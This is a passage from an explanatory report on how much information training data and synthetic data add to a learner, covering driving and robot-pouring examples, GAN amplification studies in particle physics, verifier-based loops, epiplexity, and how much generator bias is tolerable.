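The later pours are still informative in bulk. Going from 100 pours to 10,000 adds ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 nats, which makes the estimate ten times as precise. But that takes 9,900 more pours, and the next tenfold improvement would take another 990,000. A developer who already knows the spill rate to within a fraction of a percentage point has little use for the extra precision.

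The robot may also have to pour from a jug, whose spill rate is unrelated to the cup's. If it has seen 10,000 pours from the cup and 100 from the jug, the next jug pour adds a hundred times as much information as the next cup pour. More cup pours would reveal nothing about the jug. In practice, cups and jugs have a lot in common, so some knowledge carries over, but the same reasoning applies to whatever they don't share.

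The formula assumes that the examples are independent, so it overstates the information in a large dataset when they aren't. Successive frames of one video are nearly the same picture, so ten thousand of them contain much less information than ten thousand separate pours would. An exact copy of a recording adds no information for a learner that knows it is a copy.

The formula also describes an ideal learner, which extracts everything an example contains, while real networks extract only part of it. Forethought observes that today's models came to understand the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, through millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code that used the idea in different settings, not through the paper that introduced it. Most of these would have been redundant for an ideal learner. Whether data is redundant therefore depends partly on the learner,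 and a more efficient algorithm would make some of today's useful data unnecessary.

Neural networks also break the formula's technical assumptions, since many different settings of their parameters can produce the same behaviour. Researchers therefore measure how prediction error falls as a dataset grows. The result often resembles

L(D) = L_∞ + kD^(−α),

where D is the amount of data, L_∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and k and α are numbers fitted to the measurements. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more data can remove. If α is 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, ten times the data halves the reducible loss, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. Both patterns are easy to see side by side.

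| Examples already seen | Information in the next example, one parameter | Reducible loss, as a share of its value at 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 nats | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 nats | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 nats | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 nats | 13% |

Each halving of the reducible loss takes ten times as much data as the one before. Near the bottom of the table, adding 1,000 examples to 100,000 lowers that loss by only about 0.3%.

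### Why do rare events stay rare in a large dataset?

A loss curve like this one averages over the kinds of situation in the dataset, so it can look excellent even when the model handles some of them very badly.

If a car meets a situation such as a mattress sliding off the lorry in front once per million kilometres, a fleet that has driven ten million kilometres will have met it about ten times, give or take three. Driving another ten million should add ten more cases, along with ten million kilometres of mostly routine traffic. To collect a thousand cases, the fleet would have to drive a billion kilometres.

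The cases also barely affect an average. If each lasts for 100 metres of driving, all ten together make up one kilometre of the ten million. A policy that steered into the mattress every time would still have made the right decision on 99.99999% of the distance. Training that minimises average error therefore puts little pressure on the policy to correct this mistake, unless the developers give it extra weight.

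One such situation might not matter much, but if there are a thousand kinds of trouble, each as rare as the mattress, a car will meet one every thousand kilometres on average. A taxi fleet could meet several a day, most of them of kinds that appear only a handful of times in its records.

The formula for marginal information quantifies the imbalance. Suppose that handling the falling mattress depends on one unknown quantity and handling an ordinary kilometre on another, and that the car meets a falling mattress once every million kilometres on average. After ten million kilometres, the next mattress adds about 1/(2 × 10), or 0.05 nats, and the next ordinary kilometre adds 0.00000005 nats. The mattress adds a million times as much information, but it is also a million times rarer, so the two yield the same amount per kilometre driven.

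Further driving therefore improves the model slowly on both routine driving and the mattress, without favouring the routine, where the model was already much better. The large gain would come from obtaining examples of the mattress without driving the million kilometres. Generated driving scenes are attractive for this reason, provided that they show correctly how a mattress behaves.

### Can developers choose, repeat or collect data instead?

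A generator has to compete with simpler remedies, and some of these have a good record.

Careful filtering accounts for a fivefold rise in the estimated stock of good text, but robot data has to be selected differently. Ye and colleagues checked their merged collection for sudden jumps in the motion, joint positions that didn't match the recorded position of the hand, extreme values, and disagreements between the commands and the robot's state. Together with some basic validity checks, these marked 135.12 hours for exclusion, about 1.3% of the total. Such checks remove faulty recordings, but they would still pass thousands of flawless recordings of the same pour.

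The driving fleet could go further and discard redundant data, keeping all ten mattresses but only one in every 100 ordinary kilometres. Training on the remaining 100,000 or so kilometres would take about a hundredth of the computing, and mattresses would make up a hundred times as large a share of the data. By the formula, estimates about ordinary driving would become ten times less precise, but they were already extremely precise, so the loss may well be worth accepting.

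However, the fleet still has only ten examples of mattresses. Selection can rebalance a dataset and save a lot of computing, but it can't add a case that the fleet never recorded. Someone also has to find the ten examples. A search for hard braking would find most of them, but it would miss a car that drove into danger without braking hard and escaped by luck.

Repeating training data relieves a shortage of quantity because a real network doesn't absorb everything in a text at the first pass. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repetition multiplies the effective stock of data by two to five. At the growth rate above, that postpones exhaustion by between eight months and a year and a half. Repetition can't add information that the data lacks, such as how people built the spreadsheets in it.

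Developers can also train a larger model on the same text. In a simple calculation by Villalobos and colleagues, this can provide gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before they level off. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year, according to Epoch AI, so a hundredfold increase covers about three years of growth. Larger models are also more expensive to run.

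The most direct remedy for poor coverage is to record what is missing. Episodes in the collection of Ye and colleagues last about 38 seconds on average, so an operator could record a hundred pours from a jug in little more than an hour, plus the time to put the beans back. Training a video generator to fill a single known gap like this would be absurd. Companies also record missing data for office work. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, which can include the steps that a finished spreadsheet doesn't show. Forethought cites this as an example of the move towards expert data.

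Robots already at work can help to find gaps in the training data. Goldberg says that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person then steps in, much as Waymo's remote staff guide a taxi through an unfamiliar situation. Each machine takes seven seconds per package, or about 500 an hour, so it drops about 1% at most. The drops are the part of the record most likely to show something new, and the calls for help mark where they are.

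Goldberg bases his answer to the data gap on this. He wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots soon become reliable enough for paid work. The robots would then collect data as they worked, and each skill they mastered would lead to a related one. For example, Ambi has gone from sorting packages to stacking them, and Waymo has moved on to merging on motorways. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a stake in this plan, but it has the clear advantage that customers pay for the data.

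Its weakness is again coverage, because a working robot records only the situations that its job presents. A fleet of package sorters will record an enormous number of packages but no kitchens. Goldberg hopes that adding one neighbouring skill after another will eventually lead to general-purpose robots. It may, but going from a warehouse to a stranger's home is a much bigger step than going from sorting to stacking.

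Deliberate collection is also limited to cases that people have thought of and can arrange safely. An operator can tip a cup to record how a robot recovers. A driving company can push a mattress off a lorry on a test track, though probably not a thousand times in different weather, and it can't send a child into the road to record how the car responds. For these cases, the company would have to wait for accidents, stage them with dummies, or simulate them.

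## Can a generator add information that its training data lacked?

A self-driving car company cannot send a child into the road to collect training data, but it might train a generator on its existing recordings and use it to produce that scene. A theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, seems to rule out learning anything new from the generated scene.

Let θ again stand for what the learner is trying to find out about the world, D for the recordings, and S for samples from a generator trained only on D. The samples depend only on D, the training procedure and random numbers, and the last two have no connection with θ. So I(θ; S | D) = 0, which means that the samples add no information about θ for a learner that already has the recordings.

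The inequality follows quickly. The information that D and S jointly hold about θ is the same whichever the learner looks at first:

I(θ; D) + I(θ; S | D) = I(θ; S) + I(θ; D | S).

The second term on the left is zero, and the second term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D).

A generator's samples contain no more information about the world than the recordings it was trained on, however many samples it produces and however good it is.

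Particle physicists have argued about this question in unusual detail. They compare measured collisions with simulated ones, and the simulations take enormous amounts of computing. Some physicists propose to simulate a modest number of collisions with the slow simulator, train a generator on them, and use it to produce the rest much faster. The generator is often a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network makes examples and another tries to distinguish them from the training data. In this dispute, "real" examples come from the slow simulator or a known formula.

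Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2021) argue in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* that extending a simulated dataset with a GAN cannot work if the GAN replaces the whole simulation. Suppose that physicists simulate collisions involving the top quark, with its mass set to 173 GeV, and the resulting events happen to fit a mass of 175 GeV about equally well. A GAN trained on those events can produce a million more, but they will also fit both masses about equally well.

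Matchev and colleagues give a general proof that needs no information theory. An analyst can train a GAN as part of analyzing a dataset, so the best possible analysis of that dataset is at least as good as the best one that uses a GAN. They call this a tautology, and it is one under their assumption that analysts may use any method. They also point out that if a GAN could replace the simulator, physicists could just as well train one on the collider's own measurements and generate more collision data without running the collider.

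### Estimating an average

Matchev and colleagues illustrate the limit with a case simple enough to calculate. The real examples are numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the task is to estimate the curve's mean. The generator is a bell curve fitted to 100 of these numbers, so it already has the right shape, which is more than any GAN could expect. If an analyst estimates the mean from m generated numbers, the typical error is

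√(1/100 + 1/m).

The 1/100 term comes from the training numbers, whose average is typically off by 0.1. The 1/m term is the ordinary error of a finite sample, and only this term shrinks as m grows.

| Numbers in the sample | Typical error, real numbers | Typical error, generated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
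| No limit | 0 | 0.100 |

The error from generated numbers never falls below 0.1. If the training numbers average 0.1 too high, a larger generated sample only reproduces the wrong average more precisely. Matchev and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated experiments and found errors that agreed with adding the two parts in this way.

### Estimating a shape

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021) got an apparently opposite result in *GANplifying Event Samples*. They drew 100 points from a curve with two equal peaks and trained a GAN on them. To measure how well the generated points reproduced the curve's shape, they divided the true curve into 10, 20 or 50 intervals of equal probability and compared the share of generated points in each interval with the correct share.

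By this measure, 10,000 generated points were equivalent to between 150 and 500 real ones, with higher figures at finer resolution. The generator was trained on 100 real points, so the amplification factor, which is the equivalent number of real points divided by the number used for training, was about 1.5 to 5. Butter and colleagues also fitted a formula with the correct two-peaked form to the same 100 points. This fit was equivalent to roughly 300 real points with 10 intervals, 500 with 20, and close to 1,000 with 50.

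Counting is a poor way to learn a smooth curve from so few points. With 50 intervals, each should contain two of the 100 points, and chance alone typically makes the count wrong by about 1.4. But neighbouring intervals of a smooth curve have similar heights, so the count in one helps to estimate the height of the next. Counting doesn't use this information, but a neural network tends to draw smooth curves and so averages out much of the noise. The fit is even more accurate because it estimates only five numbers (the positions and widths of the two peaks and their relative height), while counting in 50 intervals estimates 49. The ratio of 49 to 5 is about the tenfold gain that Butter and colleagues found.

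This doesn't contradict the inequality, because anyone who knew that the curve was smooth could have worked out the better curve from the 100 points. The GAN had a built-in tendency towards smoothness that the counting method lacked. There is no similar gain for the mean of the bell curve, because the average of the 100 numbers already extracts everything they contain about the mean, and knowing that the curve is smooth doesn't help locate its middle.

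Matchev and colleagues accept that a GAN can improve a wasteful analysis, and they give a contrived example. Suppose an analyst always discards a random half of the events. If someone trains a GAN on all the events and gives the analyst a huge generated sample, discarding half of that sample loses almost nothing. The analyst then does as well as if there had been twice as many real events, so the amplification factor is 2. The analyst could get the same improvement more easily by keeping all the real events.

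The benefit of generated data therefore depends on whether the learner that receives it resembles the counting method or the average. A robot's policy is not an ideal learner, so it could gain from generated data. But the policy, like the generator, is a neural network that tends towards smoothness, and it may already interpolate between forty pours about as well as the generator does. Matchev and colleagues call this "interpolating from an interpolation".

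Matchev and colleagues also raise a practical objection. Butter and colleagues could calculate the amplification factor because they knew the true curve, but a physicist who knew the true curve would not need a generator. To rely on generated events, a physicist would have to predict their error without access to the truth, show that the prediction is right, and show that the error is smaller than with the training events alone. In 2021, Matchev and colleagues knew of no study that had done all three.

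### From toy curves to detectors

A gain from smoothness also appears in more realistic data. In *Calomplification*, Bieringer, Butter and colleagues (2022) studied a calorimeter, the part of a detector that measures a particle's energy by making it break up into a shower of other particles. They trained a network related to a GAN on 1,000 simulated showers and used it to generate a million. To measure the result, they held back another 218,000 simulated showers to stand in for the truth.

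For fine details of quantities such as the total energy, the generated showers were worth as many as 50,000 simulated ones. The amplification factor ranged from 10 to 50, depending on the quantity. The network also beat two standard methods of smoothing data, as well as simple counting. But the showers were images of only 10 by 10 pixels, and for coarse features the million generated showers were worth no more than about the 1,000 in the training set. Bieringer and colleagues state that such a network would not improve the estimated mean of a bell curve. Butter and several others worked on both studies, so researchers who had claimed amplification acknowledge this limit, and little dispute remains on the central point.

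*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) reviews ways to estimate the amplification factor without knowing the true distribution. One is to train several generators and measure how much they disagree about the share of samples in each region. As the number of samples from each generator, n, grows, the disagreement first shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would with real data, and then levels off because the generators differ. If the 1/√n trend, extended, reaches that level at 5,000 samples, the output is about as informative as 5,000 real examples.

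This works only if the disagreement accurately reflects the error. Generators with the same design can all make the same mistake, and in one study the method needed extra test data to correct its estimates. Another method compares generated samples with the training set, using a statistic whose expected value for two genuine samples is easy to calculate. It becomes unreliable for large amplification factors because the small training set then accounts for nearly all of the difference. The three-step demonstration that Matchev and colleagues asked for is therefore easier than it was in 2021, but it is not yet routine.

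Diefenbacher and colleagues conclude that amplification is reasonable where the smoothness assumption holds and the training data has captured every important feature. Suppose the two-peaked curve had a third, narrow peak containing 0.5% of the probability. A sample of 100 points would have about a 61% chance of missing it entirely. A generator trained on a sample that missed the peak would produce a smooth, convincing curve without it, and the generators in an ensemble trained on that sample might well agree with one another.

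For this reason they consider amplification acceptable for simulated collisions, which physicists understand and control, but warn against amplifying experimental measurements, which probably contain features nobody knows about. Robot recordings and driving logs are also measurements, so the same warning applies to them. If a fleet has never encountered a mattress falling off a lorry, a generator trained on its logs can't be expected to supply that event by assuming the data are smooth.

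### What the inequality leaves open

The data processing inequality rules out any benefit from generated data if four conditions hold: the generator learned only from D; the learner knows everything about θ that the generator's designers assumed; no outside check has influenced which samples the learner receives; and the learner can work out every consequence of its data, however long the calculation. In practice all four often fail, and generated data can then give the learner information from other data, correct assumptions it lacked, a verifier's judgments, or the results of computation it could not do itself.

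### Data from elsewhere

Most modern generators have seen far more than the dataset at hand. If E is the other data, the limit on the samples rises to

I(θ; D, E) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; E | D),

and the last term is whatever E reveals that D does not. Jang and colleagues' humanoid probably owed its progress at pouring water to data of this kind, the internet video that its video model had trained on.

Matchev and colleagues allow that a generator that imitates only a particle detector can overcome the limits of its original training set by learning from other data, provided that what it learns there carries over. It can learn from other kinds of collision, or from the measurements that physicists use to calibrate the real detector, because the detector responds to a particle in the same way whatever produced it.

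Often the learner can't use the other data directly. A robot's policy, for example, can imitate internet video only after other models have turned it into demonstrations. Matchev and colleagues describe a similar case in which physicists have simulated many collisions but have run the computationally demanding detector stage for only some of them. Analysts can do little with the unfinished collisions, but a generator trained on the finished ones can complete them. The completed set contains no more information than the finished and unfinished collisions together, but its form is one analysts can use.

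Still, the generator can add only information that the other data contains. In the detector example, it would not be useful for estimating how often rare detector faults look like a particle, because the finished collisions include too few of those faults.

### Correct assumptions

The formula that Butter and colleagues fitted to their two-peaked curve succeeded because they had correctly assumed the curve's form. Such an assumption is information about the world that people supply, like the equations in a simulator.

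Butter and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional version of the task, with points scattered around a ring. The points were equally common in every direction, but the GAN had to learn this from the data. It reproduced the ring's radial profile with an amplification factor of about four, but the distribution of directions with a factor below two. If its designers had built in the uniformity, the GAN would have reproduced the distribution of directions exactly without any data.

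Assumptions about independence can be even more productive. Bieringer and colleagues note that a detector responds to each outgoing particle separately, so responses recorded in different collisions can be recombined. This turns 1,000 recorded responses into a million ordered pairs. By the same reasoning, forty cups and forty tables make 1,600 scenes for a robot. The value of the extra scenes depends on the assumption that a cup behaves the same way on every table, which the recordings didn't establish.

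An incorrect assumption adds errors just as efficiently. For example, beans in a tilting cup may stay put for a while and then slide out together. A generator built on the assumption that everything changes gradually may show them trickling out one by one, and a policy trained on its output could learn to rely on that.

A correct assumption can help without being built into a generator. Diefenbacher and colleagues give the example of ten points from a parabola. Fitting a parabola to the points locates the curve's lowest point far better than picking the lowest of the ten. Training a generator on the ten points first, and then fitting a parabola to its output, should do no better. Similarly, if engineers can build an assumption directly into the policy, they may not need the generator. But mass conservation, which improved Schenck and colleagues' model of pinto beans, is easier to build into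 a model that predicts where beans go than into a policy that outputs joint movements.

### A verifier

A generator can also propose examples for something else to check. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, distinguish two kinds of training loop. In an *information-closed* loop, a model generates data, the next model trains on that data, and no signal enters from outside. If Zₜ is the model after t rounds, the data processing inequality applies at every round:

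I(θ; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(θ; Zₜ).

The models can at best preserve the information in the first one. The inequality doesn't by itself imply that they get worse, but in practice they usually do, because finite samples and imperfect training lose a little information each time.

An *information-open* loop includes an external signal V, such as the verdict of a software test, a physical trial or a fixed judge. The limit then becomes

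I(θ; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(θ; Zₜ) + I(θ; V | Zₜ).

The added term is the information in the signal that the model does not already have. It is an upper limit on what the model can learn from the signal, so a model can still learn nothing from a good signal if it is trained poorly.

Suppose a generator proposes 200 ways to pour from an unfamiliar jug, and a real robot tries them all. Each result provides at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely. If the expected success rate is 1%, each result provides about 0.08 bits on average. If every proposal is certain to work, the results provide no information. A verifier therefore adds the most information when the generator both succeeds and fails fairly often.

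Randomness matters in these loops because it gives the verifier different proposals to choose between, although random numbers contain no information about jugs. Developers can discard the proposals that fail and train on the rest, or use the verifier's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. Many systems for mathematics and programming work like this, with a proof checker or a software test as the verifier.

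Li and colleagues say that a signal has to be stable, or the loop closes again. They describe a model that judged whether a chatbot's answers met the user's requirements. The judge had to infer those requirements from the conversation, and it was trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms still sounded plausible. The case comes from unfinished work and they give no figures for it, but it shows how a standard can drift when nothing keeps it fixed. They add that a written list of criteria can also work in place of a strict test, if the list doesn't change.

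The claim that synthetic data improves a model *only* when the loop is open needs some care. A proof checker applies rules that fit on a few pages. A learner that knew those rules and had unlimited computing power could work out every verdict itself, so the checker would give it no new information and the added term would be zero. Proof checkers are still among the most useful verifiers, mostly because they spare a learner with limited computing power calculations that it could not do reliably. A physical trial such as the pouring trial adds new facts, because a learner that doesn't know the jug's weight or the friction of the beans cannot calculate the result.

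### Computation

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without using any human games, is the clearest example of learning by calculation. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, but the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* where the information in that network came from.

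The standard theories of information imply that training AlphaZero added hardly any information. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For AlphaZero's network, that program need contain little more than the rules, the learning algorithm and the starting point for the random numbers. But this measure ignores the thousands of hours the program would take to run on specialised chips. Someone who lacks that computing time can use the trained network but can't produce it from the program.

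Finzi and colleagues therefore define a measure for observers with limited computing power, which they call *epiplexity*. Consider every program P that can predict a dataset X within a time limit T. Each has a length in bits, |P|, and leaves some of the data unpredicted, which takes a further log₂(1/P(X)) bits to describe. Let P* be the program with the smallest expected total,

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

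The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of that best program. It measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can learn. The remaining part, E[log₂(1/P*(X))], is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer. A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats it as random predicts it as well as any other program can. A string that endlessly repeats 01 has little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy, because a short program predicts it perfectly.

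Simple computations can produce very different amounts of structure. Finzi and colleagues took a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and applied a fixed rule 48 times. The rule sets each cell's next state based only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted it perfectly, so there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the final row was effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they discovered more patterns, which means high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to run. Running a program can therefore create a lot for a limited learner to discover, but it can also create noise or something trivial.

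A generator that does a long calculation can provide structure of this sort. For example, an engineer could use a good world model to try thousands of ways of tilting a cup and train the policy on the best ones. The policy would learn movements that appeared explicitly in neither the recordings nor the world model. These movements would give no new information to a learner with unlimited computing power, but they are useful to a small network on a robot, which has a fraction of a second to choose its next movement.

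### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The easier of their two methods uses the loss curve, which shows how badly a network predicts each new batch of data during training. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final loss. This area is large when the loss falls a long way over a long time, which means the network has absorbed a lot of structure, and small when the loss never falls or falls at once and stays flat. However, the method treats the difference between two upper limits as an upper limit, which is not strictly valid.

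The more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher, which has usually trained on the real data, and adds up how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at every step. This gives an explicit recipe for rebuilding the student, and the recipe's length is an upper limit on the information needed to specify a network that performs that well. The method typically takes two to ten times as long as estimating from the loss curve. The loss-curve estimates tend to be several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order. Among the datasets that Finzi and colleagues compared, web text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

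The researchers also tested whether models learn more useful things from data with higher epiplexity. They trained one model on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two models did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the one trained on the harder order was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A comparison of two orders can't establish a general rule.

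Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model can learn from the data, whether or not that structure is relevant to the task. This caveat matters more for robots than for chess. AlphaZero practised with the true rules, so what it learned applied to the real game. A learned world model gets some of the rules wrong, and a policy that practises in it will learn from the wrong rules as readily as from the right ones.

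## How much error in generated data is tolerable, and what happens when it feeds back?

A generator that makes errors can still be worth using. How much error a developer can tolerate depends mostly on how much real data is available, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the average weight of the beans a robot spills, in units that make the standard deviation from pour to pour equal to 1. She has n real pours, and their average is typically off by 1/√n. She also has a generator, trained on other data, that can produce as many pours as she likes. With enough of them, their average has no sampling error left, but it is still off by some amount b because the generator is slightly wrong about beans. If she gives the generated average a weight of w and the real one a weight of 1 − w, the mean squared error of the combination is

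(1 − w)²/n + w²b².

This is smallest when w = 1/(1 + nb²), and it then equals

1/(n + 1/b²).

Real pours alone would give 1/n, so the generator is worth 1/b² real pours.

| Generator's bias, b | Worth in real pours | Typical error with 100 real pours (0.100 without the generator) | Typical error with 10,000 real pours (0.0100 without the generator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.045 | 0.0098 |
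| 0.1 | 100 | 0.071 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 0.095 | 0.0100 |

With 100 real pours, the best of these generators cuts the error by more than half. With 10,000, it cuts it by about 2%, and the other two make almost no difference. At the threshold b = 1/√n, the generator is exactly as useful as the real data.

To choose the right weight, the engineer has to know roughly how large b is. If she also knew its direction, she could subtract it and have a perfect generator. Suppose she has 100 real pours and assumes a bias of 0.05 when it is really 0.3. She then gives the generator a weight of 0.8, and her typical error rises to 0.24, more than twice what it would be without the generator.

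She may not be able to detect the bias from her own data. With 100 real pours, the two averages would typically differ by 0.1 through chance alone, which is enough to hide a bias of 0.05. She would need about 1,600 real pours for a bias of that size to be twice the chance variation, and by then the generator's 400 would add only a quarter to what she had. In this example, checking the generator takes about four times as much real data as the generator is worth, unless she has other evidence about it, such as its record on similar tasks.

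Many people pool the two sources without weighting them. If the engineer mixes 10,000 real pours with 10,000 generated ones that have a bias of 0.05, her typical error rises from 0.010 to 0.026, but the standard formula for 20,000 pours would put it at 0.007. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) warns of both problems, biased estimates and understated uncertainty, and describes a partial remedy from work on privacy. The remedy is to produce several synthetic datasets, each with a different plausible setting of the generator's parameters, so that analysts can see how much their results vary. This can't reveal an error that all the settings share.

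The calculation also assumes that the generator's error is independent of the error in the engineer's sample. If she trained the generator on her own 100 pours, it will share their errors. Suppose the real and generated averages are each typically off by 0.1. If their errors are independent, the generator adds as much information as 100 more real pours, but with a correlation of 0.9 it adds only as much as about 5.

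Generators trained only on the available data can still help when that data has regularities that a plain average ignores. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, trained generators on short simulations of how an energy difference within a molecular system fluctuates over time. Trajectories from generators trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation gave estimates about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation, an amplification factor of 2.5 to 5. Beyond that point, generating more trajectories did not improve the estimates.

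### What if the generator leaves part of the world out?

A single number such as b doesn't show where a generator goes wrong. The generator may simulate pours from a cup accurately but never produce a pour from a jug.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, analyse such gaps for a model that sorts examples into two classes, such as pours that will spill and pours that won't. They assume generated examples are labelled the same way as real ones, so the only possible error is in which examples the generator produces.

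Training on generated data provably works if the data includes every kind of real example and none is much rarer in it than in reality. The error then falls with the number of examples at the same rate as with real data, up to a constant factor that depends on the largest shortfall. For example, if jug pours are 1% of real pours but 0.1% of generated ones, and no other kind of pour has a larger shortfall, avoidable mistakes are at most ten times as common in reality as in the generated data. A milder condition, which limits only the average shortfall, gives a slower rate.

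If the generated data contain no jugs, the guarantee no longer holds. A flexible enough model could predict every generated pour correctly and still be wrong about every real jug. No amount of generated data would distinguish it from a good model, because the two behave identically on everything the generator produces. This is true even if the generated examples are extremely close to the real ones, since a flexible model can change its answer in the gap between them.

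Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how abruptly answers can change. Suppose a model gives each pour a score, and a positive score means "will spill". Suppose also that the score can change by at most 1 per centimetre of vessel width. If a generated pour scores 2, the score must stay positive for vessels less than two centimetres wider or narrower. If the true answer also changes gradually, a correct answer about one generated pour is correct for a neighbourhood of similar pours. The extra error on real pours is then at most the probability that a real pour falls outside all such neighbourhoods.

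To see which case applies to modern image generators, the researchers took 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears, had a model caption each one, and gave the captions to four generators, which produced 32,200 images. Many of these images look photorealistic to people, but a neural network could tell them from the real photographs with very high accuracy. The generators may therefore have missed most of the real distribution in the strict mathematical sense.

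A detectable difference between generated and real images need not harm a model trained on the generated ones. A faint texture unrelated to bears would be enough to separate the two sets, but it would not affect a model that recognises bears by their shape. The researchers built the worst case by training a model on generated images with correct labels and real images with swapped labels. It had an error rate of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, but they say that such a model would almost certainly never arise in normal training. When they trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images alone, the networks that made more errors on generated test images also made more on real ones, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92.

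A developer could therefore use generated images to judge roughly which network is better, but would still need real images to measure how often it fails. Odunlami and colleagues reach the same conclusion about validation. They also advise training on many more generated examples than would be needed with real data, because results with generated data varied more from run to run in their small-scale tests.

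The assumption about labels is the hardest to apply to robots. An image generator given the caption "bear" usually produces a picture of a bear, but a video generator has to predict whether the beans spill. If its video shows them leaking through the side of the cup, the example has the wrong label, and generating videos of more cups will not correct it.

Results on choosing generated examples rest on a similar assumption. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) studied linear models trained on real and generated data together, assuming that both follow the same relation between inputs and outputs. They proved that the generated inputs can have a different average from the real ones without doing harm, provided the real dataset isn't too small compared with the generated one. A difference in covariance, meaning how much the inputs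 vary and which of them vary together, does affect the error.

For example, it would not matter if every generated pour started from a slightly fuller cup than the real ones, but it could matter if the generated cups were all equally full. In some settings, matching the covariance of the real data is the best possible choice. Rezaei and colleagues turned this into a procedure for selecting generated images, and report that it did as well as, and often better than, several recent methods across different networks, datasets and generators. A shift in the average does matter when a model trains on generated data alone, because there are no real examples to make up for it.

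### When does adding generated images raise accuracy?

Many successful uses of generated images rely on generators trained on huge external datasets, so it is hard to tell what the generation itself contributed. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, avoided this problem by training each generator only on the images available to the classifier. They then trained the classifier from scratch on those images plus the generator's output. They tested four generators, four kinds of classifier and six datasets.

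They also derived a limit on how far such a classifier can fall short of the best one of its kind. With n real images and α generated images for each real one, its two most informative terms are

(2α/(1 + α))·d + √(log(1/δ)/((1 + α)n)),

where δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The distance d between the real and generated distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Adding generated images increases the first term, which is the cost of training on the wrong distribution, and reduces the second, which is the cost of having few examples. The second term can fall by only about 1/√n, so generated images improve this limit only if d is small compared with 1/√n. This is the same threshold as for the engineer's bias b.

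The limit is far too pessimistic as a forecast. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifiers had about 45,000 real training images, which makes 1/√n about 0.005. Kua and Song estimated that d was at least 0.03 even for the best generator, so the formula gives no reason to expect improvement, yet three of the four classifiers improved. Kua and Song use the formula only to explain trends, such as why generators further from the real distribution tended to help less on five of the six datasets.

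The measured accuracies depend heavily on the classifier. The figures below are for the same standard type of diffusion model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and DermaMNIST (images of skin lesions).

| Dataset and classifier | Real images only | 0.2 generated per real | 1 generated per real | 8 generated per real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
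| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.5% | 83.7% | 86.3% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 43.0% | 47.3% | 65.7% |
| DermaMNIST, vision transformer | 77.6% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 72.6% |

ConvNeXt-V2 gained accuracy at every ratio, but its gain of nearly 24 points on CIFAR-100 still left it 11 points below ResNet-18 trained without generated images, so changing the classifier would have improved accuracy more. ResNet-18 lost slightly on CIFAR-10 at every ratio, and on CIFAR-100 it gained only at a ratio of 8, by less than half a point. The result on skin lesions is harder to interpret because the generator produced equal numbers of each class, while about two thirds of the test images belong to a single class.

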